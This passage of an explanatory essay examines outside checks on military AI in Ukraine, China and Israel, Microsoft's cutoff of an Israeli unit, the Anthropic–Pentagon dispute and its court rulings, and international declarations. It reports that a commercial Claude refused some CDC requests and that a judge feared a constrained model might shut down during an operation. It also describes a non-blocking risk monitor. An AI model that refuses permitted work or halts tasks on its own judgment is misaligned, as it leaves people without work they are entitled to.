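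Ukraine is seeking to join the European Union, which would bring it under the union's AI Act. The act sets strict rules for risky uses of AI but excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

Foreign governments and companies can impose limits on Ukraine more quickly than its parliament can. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukraine also lost access to some commercial satellite images during that time. In 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to limit the use of its Starlink network for controlling drones. Delta's frontline users also depend on Starlink.

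These cases show how dependent Ukraine is, but neither decision made its targeting more careful. The United States wanted to push Ukraine towards peace talks, and SpaceX didn't want its network to be used as a weapon. An ally concerned about accuracy could require Ukraine to disclose the false-alarm rate for Avengers in return for data or money. Germany would have its own reason to ask for that rate, since it is the first country due to get Delta.

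### Party control in China

The PLA serves the Chinese Communist Party. China's legislature approves a total for the defence budget each year but doesn't examine weapons programmes in public. Military courts and the PLA's corruption inspectors answer to Xi's Central Military Commission. No independent auditor, court or newspaper can force the PLA to explain a mistake.

Party control can still restrain AI where AI threatens the Party's own authority, but the Party has much less at stake in how well a recognition model distinguishes fishing boats from naval militia boats. Stokes expects China's leaders to hesitate to use AI for strategic or political decisions, partly because the technology is immature and partly because they insist on tight control, especially over nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear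 weapons.

The inspectors can be severe. In 2023 the PLA asked the public to report corruption in equipment purchases going back to 2017. Such scrutiny may stop an officer from buying worthless software from a friend, but it won't show how often properly purchased software is wrong.

China's statements abroad sound stricter than they are. In 2018 its diplomats backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined these weapons very narrowly, as ones that nobody can stop once started and that can evolve on their own in unexpected ways. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. In a 2021 position paper, China called for people to keep control of weapons and for new weapons to comply with the laws of war.

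Stokes calls China's policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous because it leaves room to field them if the technology matures. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons, and it has said at UN talks that national reviews are useful to some extent. It doesn't publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders can't tell how its lawyers treat AI.

### How outsiders found out

Americans learned about Maven from the Pentagon, which announced it, described it to reporters and asked Congress to fund it. But the news that Google was working on the project came from a leak in 2018. Staff protests followed and ended Google's role.

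Israeli officers publicly praised AI for years before the 2023 war, but most of what outsiders know about its errors and the rules for checking targets came later, from soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists. Those soldiers took a legal risk, and Israeli journalists must submit articles on security matters to a military censor.

Ukraine's defence ministry has published many figures for targets destroyed. It needs foreign money and wants to sell its technology, so it has good reason to promote Delta and little reason to count Delta's mistakes.

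China's procurement notices are unusual because the PLA wrote them for bidders, not foreign readers. Some later went offline, so researchers now depend partly on copies that others saved, and counts of the notices are harder to repeat.

Of these channels, only the leaks from Israel gave outsiders both an error rate for people on a target list and an account of how long reviewers spent on each person, but they are also the hardest to verify. Budgets and official announcements are more reliable, but a government can publish them without revealing whether its software picks the right people.

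### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli unit shows how little a supplier may know about its customer. In May 2025, after staff protests, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own computers.

In August the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, with much of the data held in the Netherlands. Their sources said intelligence from the calls had helped officers prepare air strikes. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

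Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The records showed how much storage the unit used and where. Microsoft already had these records, and its terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, but it did not act until journalists reported what the storage was for.

The effect was limited. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Amazon and Google may have less freedom to do the same. Journalists reported in October 2025 that their joint cloud contract with Israel forbids them to cut off particular government bodies.

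### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set limits in advance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

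That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. The fullest public record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

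On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts over dangers such as sabotage. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits. When Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

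The two designations went to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

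A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought Hegseth had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

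The judges disagreed partly about how much harm Anthropic's limits could do. The two disputed restrictions were promises in a contract. According to Lin, Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The national security version of Claude included a monitor that scored each request's risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models.

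Katsas's concern still has some basis, because a company also shapes a model's behaviour in training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the military used a different version with fewer restrictions. A refusal during a military operation would be much more serious. But Lin pointed out that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't inspect.

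The dispute also raises the question of whether a company should set such limits. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier can't benefit from becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's managers, and a company might set limits for commercial reasons. But a refusal is only a veto if the military can't buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

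AFPI says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Those supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries, and some Catholic theologians, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same record shows that in April the court refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during the war with Iran. The Pentagon had barred other contractors from using Claude but wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

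On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it reversed panels that had sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Until the court decides, the September ruling leaves one designation in force.

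Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business. Other suppliers will have noticed, and they can avoid a similar designation by accepting "any lawful use". A ruling for Anthropic would protect a company's right to criticize the government without reprisal, but the Pentagon could still buy a model without the two restrictions.

### International declarations

Governments have signed several declarations on military AI since 2023, none of them legally binding. The main series comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China endorsed the call to action at the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but didn't sign, and Ukraine wasn't there.

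At the same summit, the United States launched its own declaration. It calls on armed forces to test military AI, train its users, keep it auditable and make sure they can switch it off. Unlike Article 36, it clearly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Ukraine has endorsed it, but China has not. Israel had not joined when the declaration took effect that November.

Support among the largest military powers has since weakened. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Ukraine was one of them, but the United States and China did not sign.

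The United States and Israel have also signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which will bind the countries that ratify it. But the treaty does not cover national defence.
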